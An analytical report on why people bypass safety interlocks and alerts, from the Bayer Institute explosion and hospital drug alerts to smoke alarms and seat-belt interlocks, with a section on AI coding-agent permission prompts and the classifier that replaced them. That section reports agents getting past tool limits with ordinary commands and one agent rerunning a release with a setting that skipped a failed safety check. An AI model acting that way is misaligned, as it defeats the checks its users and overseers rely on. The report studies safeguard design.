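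The bypass also removed much more protection than the operators usually needed to remove. They wanted to start the pump with the contents 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature. But the bypass switched off the temperature check entirely, so it also let the pump start on the day of the explosion, when the contents were at least 70 degrees too cold. If engineers had studied the problem and found 125 °C safe, they could have lowered the interlock's limit to that temperature, which would have permitted the usual start-up and still prevented this one. Similarly, a nurse who uses a jailbreak to get an answer about a drug dose may also disable refusals that never blocked her questions.

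Production pressure helps explain why the staff restarted the unit before it was ready and carried on as faults accumulated. They were also running out of clean solvent, and the residue treater was the last stage of the system that recovered it. But pressure explains the habit of bypassing the interlock less well, because if the heater could not reach 135 °C, operators would have needed the bypass even with plenty of time.

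The new control system made equipment faults harder to diagnose. It used different units for some measurements, and operators attached paper conversion sheets to their consoles. One operator told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing" about the amounts to use. Management had assumed experience with the same control system in the Larvin unit would be enough training.

The written procedures were little help. They ran to more than 1,000 pages, and the version in use was an unapproved draft without instructions for the new controls. Some of the prescribed steps also worked poorly. For example, the vessel was supposed to drain continuously under automatic control, but the slow flow often clogged the outlet pipe, so operators drained it by hand in batches. Bypassing the interlock was one of several workarounds, and operators had little reason to trust the written procedure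 as a guide to what was safe.

In 2005, a team reviewing the unit's hazards for Bayer assumed that the interlocks would always work, so it saw no need for further protection against a runaway reaction. The vessel's relief system was designed for at most 280 pounds of methomyl, but the vessel contained thousands of pounds on the night of the explosion. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by judging a model safe on the assumption that nobody will get past its filter.

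### What a sanctioned override requires

Plants sometimes have good reason to suspend an interlock, for instance to test a sensor or get through an unusual start-up. In a well-run plant, someone other than the operator assesses the risk of the override and gives written permission, which expires at a set time. While the interlock is off, another protection takes its place, such as a worker who watches a gauge and can close a valve. The staff also keep a log so that the next shift knows what is off, why, and when it must go back on.

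At Institute, bypassing a safety interlock required a password that control room operators were not supposed to have, and engineers were supposed to approve the change. A US industry standard also calls for key locks or passwords on bypass switches. But the supervisors' open logins made the password useless, and the Board found that management did not strictly enforce its policy. The 2005 hazard team had noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes in the old control system, but it did not recommend restricting their access.

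An enforced time limit could have caught the bypass on the circulation interlock. A contractor had put that bypass in place while installing the new controls, for reasons unrelated to the weak heater, and nobody removed it before the restart.

Laboratory sampling was the obvious substitute for the interlock. The procedures required workers to test the vessel's contents before adding waste and once a day afterwards, but the workers did neither. The Board considered sampling a weak safeguard anyway, because results took more than an hour. That delay seems less serious in this accident than the Board suggested, because waste entered at only about 1.5 gallons a minute. An hour's wait would have added about 90 gallons, and the vessel took some 14 hours to become 30% full. A better objection is that the procedures did not require anyone to test the incoming waste, and the pipework had no point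 for sampling it.

The plant had an electronic log, and the control system displayed the status of every safety interlock. But the staff never logged that they had skipped the filling and heating steps, and a status display can't replace a record of who bypassed an interlock, why, and until when.

An explosion in the same unit killed one worker in 1993, when the plant had a different owner. Investigators recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks to cover temporary bypasses during start-up. In 2008, operators were still bypassing interlocks during start-up without effective control.

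### What Bayer changed

Only one of the Board's 2011 recommendations to Bayer dealt directly with bypasses. The Board asked the company to consider in its hazard analyses the risk that people would intentionally bypass safeguards. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017), Bayer revised its policies and trained its staff by July 2011, and by March 2017 it had shown that the analyses at all its US plants met the new rules. This corrects the 2005 team's assumption, but an analysis doesn't by itself control who can switch off an interlock. The Board didn't recommend that Bayer set time limits on bypasses or keep a log of them.

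The Board also asked for accurate procedures for every operating mode, including start-up, and for an independent study of the control rooms at Institute. In an earlier *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the Board accepted that Bayer had carried out the study and fixed the problems it found.

In 2015, Bayer agreed to a $5.6 million settlement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bayer CropScience to Enhance Safeguards at Chemical Facilities in Four States*. The settlement included a $975,000 penalty, about $4.23 million for local emergency and environmental projects, and about $452,000 for safety measures at Bayer's plants. The District Court approved the agreement the next year. For at least ten years, Bayer must try to reduce departures from its written procedures and report on its progress every six months.

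Bayer's largest change was to remove the hazard itself. It never reopened the methomyl unit and bought methomyl from suppliers instead. In January 2011, it announced that it would stop making and using methyl isocyanate at Institute, and the Board later found that Bayer had removed all regulated substances from the site. Under ISO 12100, this would count as inherently safe design, although the Board's chairman at the time understood that Bayer had given up methyl isocyanate for business reasons.

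## False trips, needless alerts and permission prompts

At the Bayer plant, operators ran a centrifuge by hand because they wrongly blamed its automatic stops on an electrical fault. False trips do happen, and many engineers believe that frequent ones lead people to bypass the system. But the specialists in the Quebec trial never marked unreliable safeguards as an incentive for bypassing.

A safety system can miss a danger or trip when there is none, and making one error less likely often makes the other more likely. AI filters have the same problem. The tradeoff is easiest to see in chemical plants, where engineers can calculate it.

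### How a shutdown system fails

A plant's shutdown system consists of sensors, a controller, and valves or other equipment that make the process safe. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes one that protects a tank. A sensor measures the pressure. If the pressure goes over a limit, the controller typically cuts the signal to a small electric valve, which makes the main shutdown valve close.

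The sensor can fail dangerously by sticking at a normal reading. The staff may not find out until the next test, or until the pressure rises and the plant doesn't shut down. The sensor can also signal high pressure when the pressure is normal, and then the plant shuts down needlessly.

A needless shutdown can do harm, even though standards class it as a "safe" failure. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that it interrupts production, strains equipment and lowers people's confidence in the system. The plant then has to restart, which is risky, as the explosion at Institute showed. Sometimes the false trip is itself dangerous, such as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving.

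### One sensor, two sensors or three

Designers can add sensors and choose how many must agree before the plant shuts down. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives simplified formulas for the common arrangements. They need four quantities:

- λ is the rate at which a sensor fails dangerously without anyone noticing.
- T is the time between tests.
- s is the rate at which a sensor sends false signals.
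- r is the time needed to repair a sensor that has sent one.

With one sensor, the chance that it has failed unnoticed grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, and averages λT/2. Engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does nothing when a danger arises. Every false signal shuts the plant down, so the rate of false trips is s.

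With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, the system misses a danger only if both have failed. The chance of both having failed is about (λt)² at time t after a test, which averages λ²T²/3 over the time T between tests. But either sensor can also send a false signal, so the rate of false trips doubles to 2s.

If two of three sensors must agree to trip the system, it misses a danger when any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is three times λ²T²/3, or λ²T². A false trip requires one of the three sensors to send a false signal and one of the other two to do the same before the first is repaired. The first event happens at a rate of 3s and the second has a probability of about 2sr, so the rate of false trips is about 6s²r.

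Suppose each sensor has one dangerous unnoticed failure and ten false signals per million hours. Staff test each sensor once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and a repair takes 8 hours.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 = 0.0044 | 0.088 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | λ²T²/3 = 0.000026 | 0.175 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | λ²T² = 0.000077 | 0.00004 |

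A single sensor misses about one danger in 228 and causes a false trip about every 11 years. Adding a second sensor, so that either can trip the system, makes a missed danger 171 times less likely, but false trips come about every six years. If two of three sensors must agree, the system misses three times as many dangers as the two-sensor system, but false trips almost disappear.

A system can be very reliable and still produce mostly false trips, because real dangers are rare. If the pressure in this tank really exceeds the limit once every ten years, nearly half the trips from a single sensor are false. With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, almost two thirds are false. An operator who has seen only a few trips could reasonably guess that the next one will be false too.

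### When all the sensors fail together

On these figures, the arrangement with three sensors would cause a false trip about once in 24,000 years, but that estimate isn't credible because the formulas assume that sensors fail independently. In practice, the same technician may miscalibrate all three, or a cold night may freeze the pipes that lead to them. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they usually allow for it by assuming that a fixed share of failures, called β, affects every sensor at once.

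For the arrangements with several sensors, this adds βλT/2 to the probability of missing a danger. It also adds βs to the rate of false trips when two of three sensors must agree. The terms for independent failures become slightly smaller.

If β is 5%, much of the gain disappears. When either of two sensors can trip the plant, the probability of missing a danger rises from 0.000026 to 0.00024, making the pair 18 times better than a single sensor instead of 171 times. When two of three must agree, the probability rises from 0.000077 to 0.00029, making the three sensors 15 times better than a single one instead of 57 times. The two-of-three arrangement now has 0.0044 false trips a year, or one in about 226 years, which is still a twentieth of a single sensor's rate.

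Common-cause failure also changes which arrangement looks best. The two arrangements now miss dangers almost equally often, but the one with two sensors has about forty times as many false trips. Adding more sensors of the same type would help little, because shared faults already account for most of the missed dangers. A sensor that works on a different principle might help more.

The 5% is only an assumption, and the right figure may differ for missed dangers and false trips. For example, Lundteigen and Rausand note that a stuck mechanism can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close when it shouldn't.

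Some false trips happen even when every sensor works as designed. Reflected sunlight can set off a fire detector, and so can the real flame of a welder's torch. If three identical detectors face the same welder, they may well all react, so requiring two to agree doesn't help. Most false alarms from AI filters are of this kind. The filter classifies a harmless request as dangerous, and a second filter trained on similar data may do the same.

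IEC 61511, the main standard for shutdown systems in the process industry, requires designers to state the maximum acceptable rate of false trips for each safety function. Ye reports that engineers often ignore this requirement and concentrate on missed dangers, partly because the standard gives no formula for false trips. He warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the system, but he gives no measurements of how often this happens.

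### Drug alerts in hospitals

Medicine has many more measurements. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software can check the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs, and show an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. Overriding it this way is a sanctioned override rather than a defeat, because the alert stays active for the next patient.

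Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review that covers only drug interaction warnings, pooled earlier studies and estimated a rate of 79.8%.

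These rates don't show whether doctors ignore good warnings or sensibly dismiss poor ones. To find out, researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to check each override against the patient's records and published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these judges found between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and between 0% and 95% for drug interactions alone. Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the alerts and between the judges' criteria, since differences between doctors can hardly explain it.

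*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Combining two types of blood thinner caused almost half the alerts. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In most of the other cases, doctors were already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant to the patient.

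But doctors also override warnings they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care practices that had tried to screen out unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Since the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of inappropriate overrides among all doctors may be lower.

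A doctor can appropriately override an alert that was correct. Two of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient and that they would adjust the dose as recommended. These doctors took the warning seriously, but their responses still count as overrides, so the override rate exaggerates how often doctors disregard alerts.

### Alert fatigue and other explanations

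The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, meaning that people who receive too many needless alerts stop paying attention to any alerts. Researchers have rarely tested this explanation directly. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way.

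Ray and colleagues also point out that fatigue should make doctors override every type of alert at similar rates, because a doctor who has stopped reading alerts can't tell them apart. But in one study they discuss, override rates varied greatly by type. The doctors may have been reading the alerts and misjudging some of them, in which case clearer warnings would help more than fewer. Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level.

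The most direct test among these studies gave mixed results. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Both findings fit the idea that needless alerts overload people. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them.

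Low acceptance rates could also lead to more reminders. If an ignored reminder to vaccinate a patient returns at the next visit, clinicians who ignore reminders will receive more of them, including more repeats. Repeats may also deserve less attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert about a painkiller was more likely to be overridden, and suggests this may be because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

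Ancker and colleagues mention a study in which the override rate fell after a hospital system dropped irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen even if no doctor behaved differently, because the dropped alerts were presumably the ones that doctors overrode most. To test for a change in behavior, it would be better to measure whether doctors accepted more of the remaining alerts.

The drug studies show that needless alerts and overrides occur together, but not that needless alerts make doctors ignore useful ones. They also measure how people respond to a safeguard that stays on. Evidence on staff who switch one off is rarer. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and other vital signs, mentions cases in which nurses worn out by alarms deliberately disabled or avoided them.

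### A randomised test with smoke alarms

The best evidence that false alarms cause people to defeat safety devices comes from home smoke alarms. Of the two common types, ionisation alarms usually react faster to flames but also react more to particles from cooking. Photoelectric alarms usually react faster to smouldering fires and give fewer needless alarms. Researchers can vary the number of false alarms by giving each household one type at random, so that cautious or careless people don't choose their own.

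*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) compared the two types of alarm in 761 households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of the ionisation alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason was a disconnected or missing battery. According to the University of Washington's *not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008), residents most often cite needless alarms as their reason for removing or disconnecting a battery.

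A second trial, reported by Yang, Jones and colleagues in *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, found a smaller effect in 628 homes in rural Iowa. After 42 months, 25.6% of households with ionisation alarms said the one nearest the kitchen had gone off needlessly in the past year, compared with 13.3% of households with photoelectric alarms. By then, 80.0% of the ionisation alarms near the kitchen still worked, compared with 86.4% of the photoelectric ones. After the first year, there had been almost no difference in the share still working.

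Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how much of this difference was due to needless alarms. When they adjusted for the alarms that households reported, the effect of the alarm type shrank by a little over 15%. This probably understates the effect of needless alarms, because the survey asked only about the previous 12 months. A household that removed the battery in the second year would have had no needless alarms to report in the fourth.

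False alarms weren't the only reason alarms stopped working. The researchers also assigned battery types at random, and long-life lithium batteries raised the share of working alarms by 7.9 percentage points without a clear effect on needless alarms.

Together, the trials make it very likely that false alarms cause some people to defeat a safeguard, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a factory. Taking out a smoke alarm's battery requires no tools, nobody inspects the alarm afterwards, and the household notices no loss unless there is a fire. An operator needs more skill to bypass a shutdown system and may lose their job for doing it.

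### Coding agents that ask permission

AI coding agents are models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. A wrong command can delete work or send passwords to a stranger, so many agents ask the user to approve certain actions first. Unlike a drug alert, such a prompt often appears simply because the agent is about to run a command, rather than because the software has detected a danger. Most prompts therefore concern harmless actions.

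Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions". The name makes the danger clear, but the setting has none of the conditions that a plant would attach to an override, such as a time limit or a second person's consent.

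By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The prompts merely annoy some of these people, but they block others. Someone who wants an agent to work through the night can't also stay awake to approve its commands. Other safeguards block users too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that misused files. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach but can also stop legitimate work such as building or testing a program. The agent may then offer to run the command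 again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve that many. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything.

To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

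This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the right answer was known. But the testers had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The decline over a session fits the idea that needless prompts wear people down, but general tiredness could also cause it, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning some testers to receive fewer prompts. It also had a commercial reason to want the prompts to look bad, because it was about to replace them.

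Another experiment suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance for which actions an agent could take, must never take, or had to ask about. In this group, the agent took 148 actions beyond its task. Participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically. This design produced fewer prompts about such actions than the other two, but people approved a larger share of those prompts. If the number of prompts were the only problem, they should have approved a smaller share.

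One reason may be that the prompts leave out what a user needs to know. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary command that builds a program. If the project includes malicious code from elsewhere, the command can also read the user's secret login keys, but the prompt shows only the build command. Even an attentive user would probably approve it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software developers and surveyed another 115. How closely the developers checked an action depended on factors such as their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. The researchers warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired. Users who turn prompts off may still keep control of the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)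 cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users auto-approve actions more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Replacing the prompts with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to approve an action.

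The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly flags any action that might be dangerous, and the second reasons more carefully about only the flagged actions. An action is stopped only if both stages flag it, like a shutdown system that trips only when both of its sensors detect danger. In a plant, that arrangement causes fewer false trips than a single sensor but misses more dangers. With the sensors in the worked example, the probability of missing a danger would double to 0.0088.

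The same trade appears in the classifier's error rates, which Anthropic published in March:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In each of the 52 real cases, an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

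Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be needless. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions. Anthropic's jailbreak filters also have to balance false alarms against missed attacks.

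Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A needless block therefore usually doesn't interrupt the user, so users have less reason to turn the classifier off. Plants can rarely do this, because a false trip stops production.

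In the August study, the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 planted commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it allowed. Letting either the testers or the classifier block a command would therefore have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. The two tended to miss the same commands, like sensors with a common cause of failure. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

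Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

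Removing the prompts also doesn't stop the agent from bypassing a safeguard. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, limits on an agent's built-in tools did not apply to commands it ran another way. For example, an agent refused permission to read a file with one tool could print the file's contents with an ordinary command. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that failed a safety check before releasing software, then tried again with a setting that skipped the check. Auto mode is designed to block that second attempt, and it includes an instruction to the agent not to look for ways around a block.

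## The American seat-belt starter interlock, 1973 to 1974

The seat-belt starter interlock kept a new American car from starting until the people in front had put on their seat belts. It raised belt use more than any earlier device. People who tire of a safeguard usually defeat it on their own machine, but drivers' complaints about the interlock led Congress to ban the requirement in 1974, after only about 14 months.

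### From the buzzer to the interlock

In the early 1970s, only 12 to 15% of Americans used the seat belts in their cars, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The federal agency for road safety, NHTSA, wanted carmakers to install air bags or automatic belts, which protect people who do nothing. Nearly all carmakers chose a cheaper alternative that NHTSA also accepted from January 1972, a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted when the car was in gear.

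Drivers could easily silence the buzzer. The sensor detected only whether the belt had been pulled out of its reel, so a driver could buckle the belt once and leave it tucked behind the seat. Tying a knot in the belt to stop it from winding back also worked.

The interlock, which NHTSA required on new cars without automatic protection from 15 August 1973, was meant to close these gaps. The starter worked only if the driver sat down first and then used the belt, so a belt that stayed buckled all week no longer counted. But according to the Transportation Research Board, pulling the belt out by more than four inches still satisfied the interlock, even if nobody latched it. Before the rule took effect, Chrysler's chief safety engineer described the device to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, as a reminder and not a "compeller", though many drivers would come to disagree.

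### A trial with rental cars

NHTSA did little testing before it imposed the rule. The main trial, reported in Cohen and Brown's *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (1973), used rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina. Cohen and Brown tested four arrangements in turn between September 1972 and January 1973: no reminder, the 1972 buzzer, a buzzer that checked the order of events, and the full interlock. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each time the driver pulled out the belt.

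Drivers used belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, 51% and 49% with the two buzzers, and 56% with the interlock. The differences among the last three could easily be due to chance, partly because bad weather and the holidays left only 94 interviews in the interlock phase. The 56% is also suspiciously low, because it should have been close to 100% if the car would not start without the belt. Some drivers may have tricked the interlock, or restarted the engine without taking the belt off, but Cohen and Brown also reported problems with the counters.

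The trial found a clearer benefit for shoulder belts. In the first two phases, the shoulder belt was separate, and most people left it unfastened. The last two phases used a single belt for lap and shoulder, as the 1974 cars would. On short trips, 78% of drivers with the interlock said they usually wore the shoulder belt, compared with 3% of those with no reminder. But 63% of drivers with the new belt and no interlock said the same, so the new belt probably explains much of the increase.

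Cohen and Brown's most useful result came from asking drivers what they would do if their own car had the same system. About a third of each group that had used a buzzer or the interlock said they would disconnect it. Others said they would modify it, and 48% of the drivers who had tried the interlock said they would use it as it was. The drivers were mostly businessmen in a hurry, but their answers were close to what car owners later did.

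### Counts at the roadside

Once the 1974 models were on the road, researchers counted belted drivers by looking into cars at intersections. Robertson, of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), organised the counts at 138 sites in and around six cities. The Transportation Research Board reports that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. The buzzer had barely increased belt use, which was 25% in 1972 cars with it and 23% in those without.

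A larger survey for NHTSA covered 19 cities between February and December 1974 and found 67% belt use in 1974 cars against 28% in 1973 cars. In both studies, belt use in the interlock cars was more than twice that in cars built a year earlier. The new belt arrived in the same cars as the interlock, so the studies can't separate their effects.

The 67% average also hides a steep fall. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, continued the counts in the same cities until June 1975. Belt use in 1974 cars fell from 76% to 43% in 17 months, mainly, it seems, because owners disconnected the interlock or found ways to trick it.

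According to monthly counts, most of the fall in belt use came before Congress lifted the requirement on 27 October 1974 and let dealers remove the device. In February 1974, belt use was 49 percentage points higher in 1974 cars than in 1973 cars. By October the gap was 23 points, and it was the same the following June. Monthly figures are noisy, but they suggest that owners had undone about half of the benefit while the rule was still in force.

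### How many people got past it

Westefeld and Phillips also telephoned 3,153 owners and drivers of 1975 cars, some of which had left the factory with the interlock before the law changed. Of the drivers whose cars came with it, 36% said the car had no warning system, and another 12% had kept only a light and buzzer. A fifth of those whose interlock still worked bypassed it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. Altogether, nearly 60% had disabled or bypassed the interlock, after owning the car for an average of about 11 months.

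Disconnecting the interlock was legal by the time of these interviews in late 1975, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have done it under the original rule. Male drivers whose system had been disabled named the dealer as responsible slightly more often than themselves.

Some sources attribute a different figure to IIHS, that 41% of drivers bypassed the interlock. This may be a misreading of Robertson's counts, in which 59% of drivers wore belts and 41% did not. The share of drivers without a belt is not a bypass rate, because a driver could buckle up to start the car and then unbuckle, leaving the interlock intact, and a driver with a disconnected interlock could still wear a belt.

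### Congress bans the requirement

Drivers who resented the interlock wrote to their representatives, and Congress responded with the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974. The law barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA then settled for a light and an audible warning that lasted four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence behind that choice of duration.

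The short, eight-second warning had little effect on belt use. In a second study, *Effectiveness of Various Safety Belt Warning Systems*, Westefeld and Phillips fitted 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport with different reminders and watched drivers leave. With the eight-second warning, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. In the telephone survey, owners of cars with the short warning reported more belt use than owners of cars with none (33% against 24%), but that comparison was not randomized.

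The change in the law also produced an accidental experiment. For a short time, dealers sold 1975 cars with the starter part of the interlock disconnected but with a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up. Westefeld and Phillips compared the systems and sorted drivers by their attitude to belts:

| System when the car was delivered | Still intact | All drivers using belts | Favourable to belts | Neutral | Opposed |
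|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 52% | 50% | 84% | 54% | 9% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 80% | 70% | 94% | 69% | 13% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 96% | 33% | 71% | 15% | 5% |

The continuous reminder increased belt use more than the interlock did, probably because fewer people disabled it. Neither had much effect on drivers who opposed belts. Most of the increase came from neutral drivers, whose belt use was 15% with the short warning, 54% with the interlock and 69% with the continuous reminder.

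The attitude scores need some caution because they partly measure the result they are supposed to explain. Drivers scored as more favourable for saying that the system had increased their belt use and for not tricking it. People who bought a car during the few months when the continuous reminder was on sale may also have differed from other buyers. But the researchers had observed 137 of the drivers with the reminder at the roadside before interviewing them, and 65% were wearing a belt, compared with 50% of observed drivers whose cars came with an interlock.

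The interlock did not create a lasting habit of wearing seat belts. *Seat Belt Usage Down* (Automotive Fleet, 1977) reports that NHTSA observed about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities and found that 29.2% of those in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 19.8% of those in 1977 models. Belt use in the 1974 models was still higher, but it had fallen to less than half its early-1974 level.

It is fair to call the interlock a success because it more than doubled belt use, or a failure because it led to NHTSA losing the power to require even a long buzzer. Factory workers who dislike a guard can bypass it, but they can rarely get the rule requiring it repealed. Car owners had more influence because they were also customers and voters. People who use AI models are in a similar position, and they can also switch to a model that refuses less.

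### Why the public rejected it

The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's intrusiveness and its hasty introduction. NHTSA ran no adequate field trials, and the public was unprepared. The interlock also kept unbelted drivers from doing harmless things, such as idling the engine to warm it up in a driveway, where a belt does little for them, or moving the car slowly.

The interlock even obstructed people who intended to buckle up. Decades later, General Motors told the Board that 70% of drivers fasten their belts some time after starting the car. If drivers in 1974 had the same habit, this happened regularly. A model that refuses a harmless request annoys its most cooperative users in the same way.

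False trips made matters worse. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes how the passenger seat's sensor could register luggage or a bag of groceries as an unbelted person and keep the car from starting. Cars had a sanctioned override for such problems, a bypass button, but it sometimes failed too. Only 11% of owners of 1975 cars with the interlock or the continuous reminder told Westefeld and Phillips of a malfunction, but the question asked about faults for which the manufacturer might be responsible, so some owners may not have reported false trips caused by objects on the seat.

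The rival explanation is that Americans in 1974 didn't accept seat belts, so they would have rejected any device that forced them to wear one. A commentator in The Detroit Bureau called the interlock "a good idea whose time simply had not come". No state yet required adults to wear belts, and many people found them uncomfortable. In a 1978 poll described by the Transportation Research Board, the public preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over interlocks or fines that force people to act.

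Attitudes to compulsion later changed. States began to pass belt laws in the mid-1980s, and belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002. This supports the rival explanation, because people who came to accept fines for not wearing a belt might also have come to accept an interlock. The Board also mentions that few people wore belts at the time, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. One repeal can't show which factor mattered more, but later trials give some idea of how drivers react to an interlock when most of them already wear belts.

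### Interlocks on the gearshift

A newer type of interlock lets the engine start but keeps the driver from shifting into gear. General Motors offered one on some 2015 models for company fleets. It unlocks after 30 seconds, so a determined driver only has to wait.

Kidd, Singer and colleagues (2018) tested a gearshift interlock for IIHS in *The effect of a gearshift interlock on seat belt use by drivers*. The Day reports that they recruited 32 people in Maryland who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt and admitted they didn't always wear one. Each drove a Chevrolet with an intermittent seat-belt reminder for a week. For the second week, half got a car with the interlock and the rest kept the reminder. The drivers thought they were comparing versions of the car.

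With the interlock, drivers wore belts for 89% of their travel time, up from 85% the week before. In the reminder group, belt use fell from 77% to 69%. The researchers estimated that the interlock made a driver 21% more likely to buckle up at some point in a trip. But much of the difference in belted travel time came from the reminder group's decline, which is hard to explain and could be chance in so small a sample. Six of the 16 drivers with the interlock got past it at least once by sitting on the belt, waiting for the interlock to deactivate or unbuckling during the trip.

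Another 16 people who said they always wore belts tried the interlock. It blocked all of them at first because they tried to shift into gear before buckling up. They don't seem to have minded much, since about 80% of all participants found the gearshift interlock acceptable, but only 32% favoured an interlock on the ignition.

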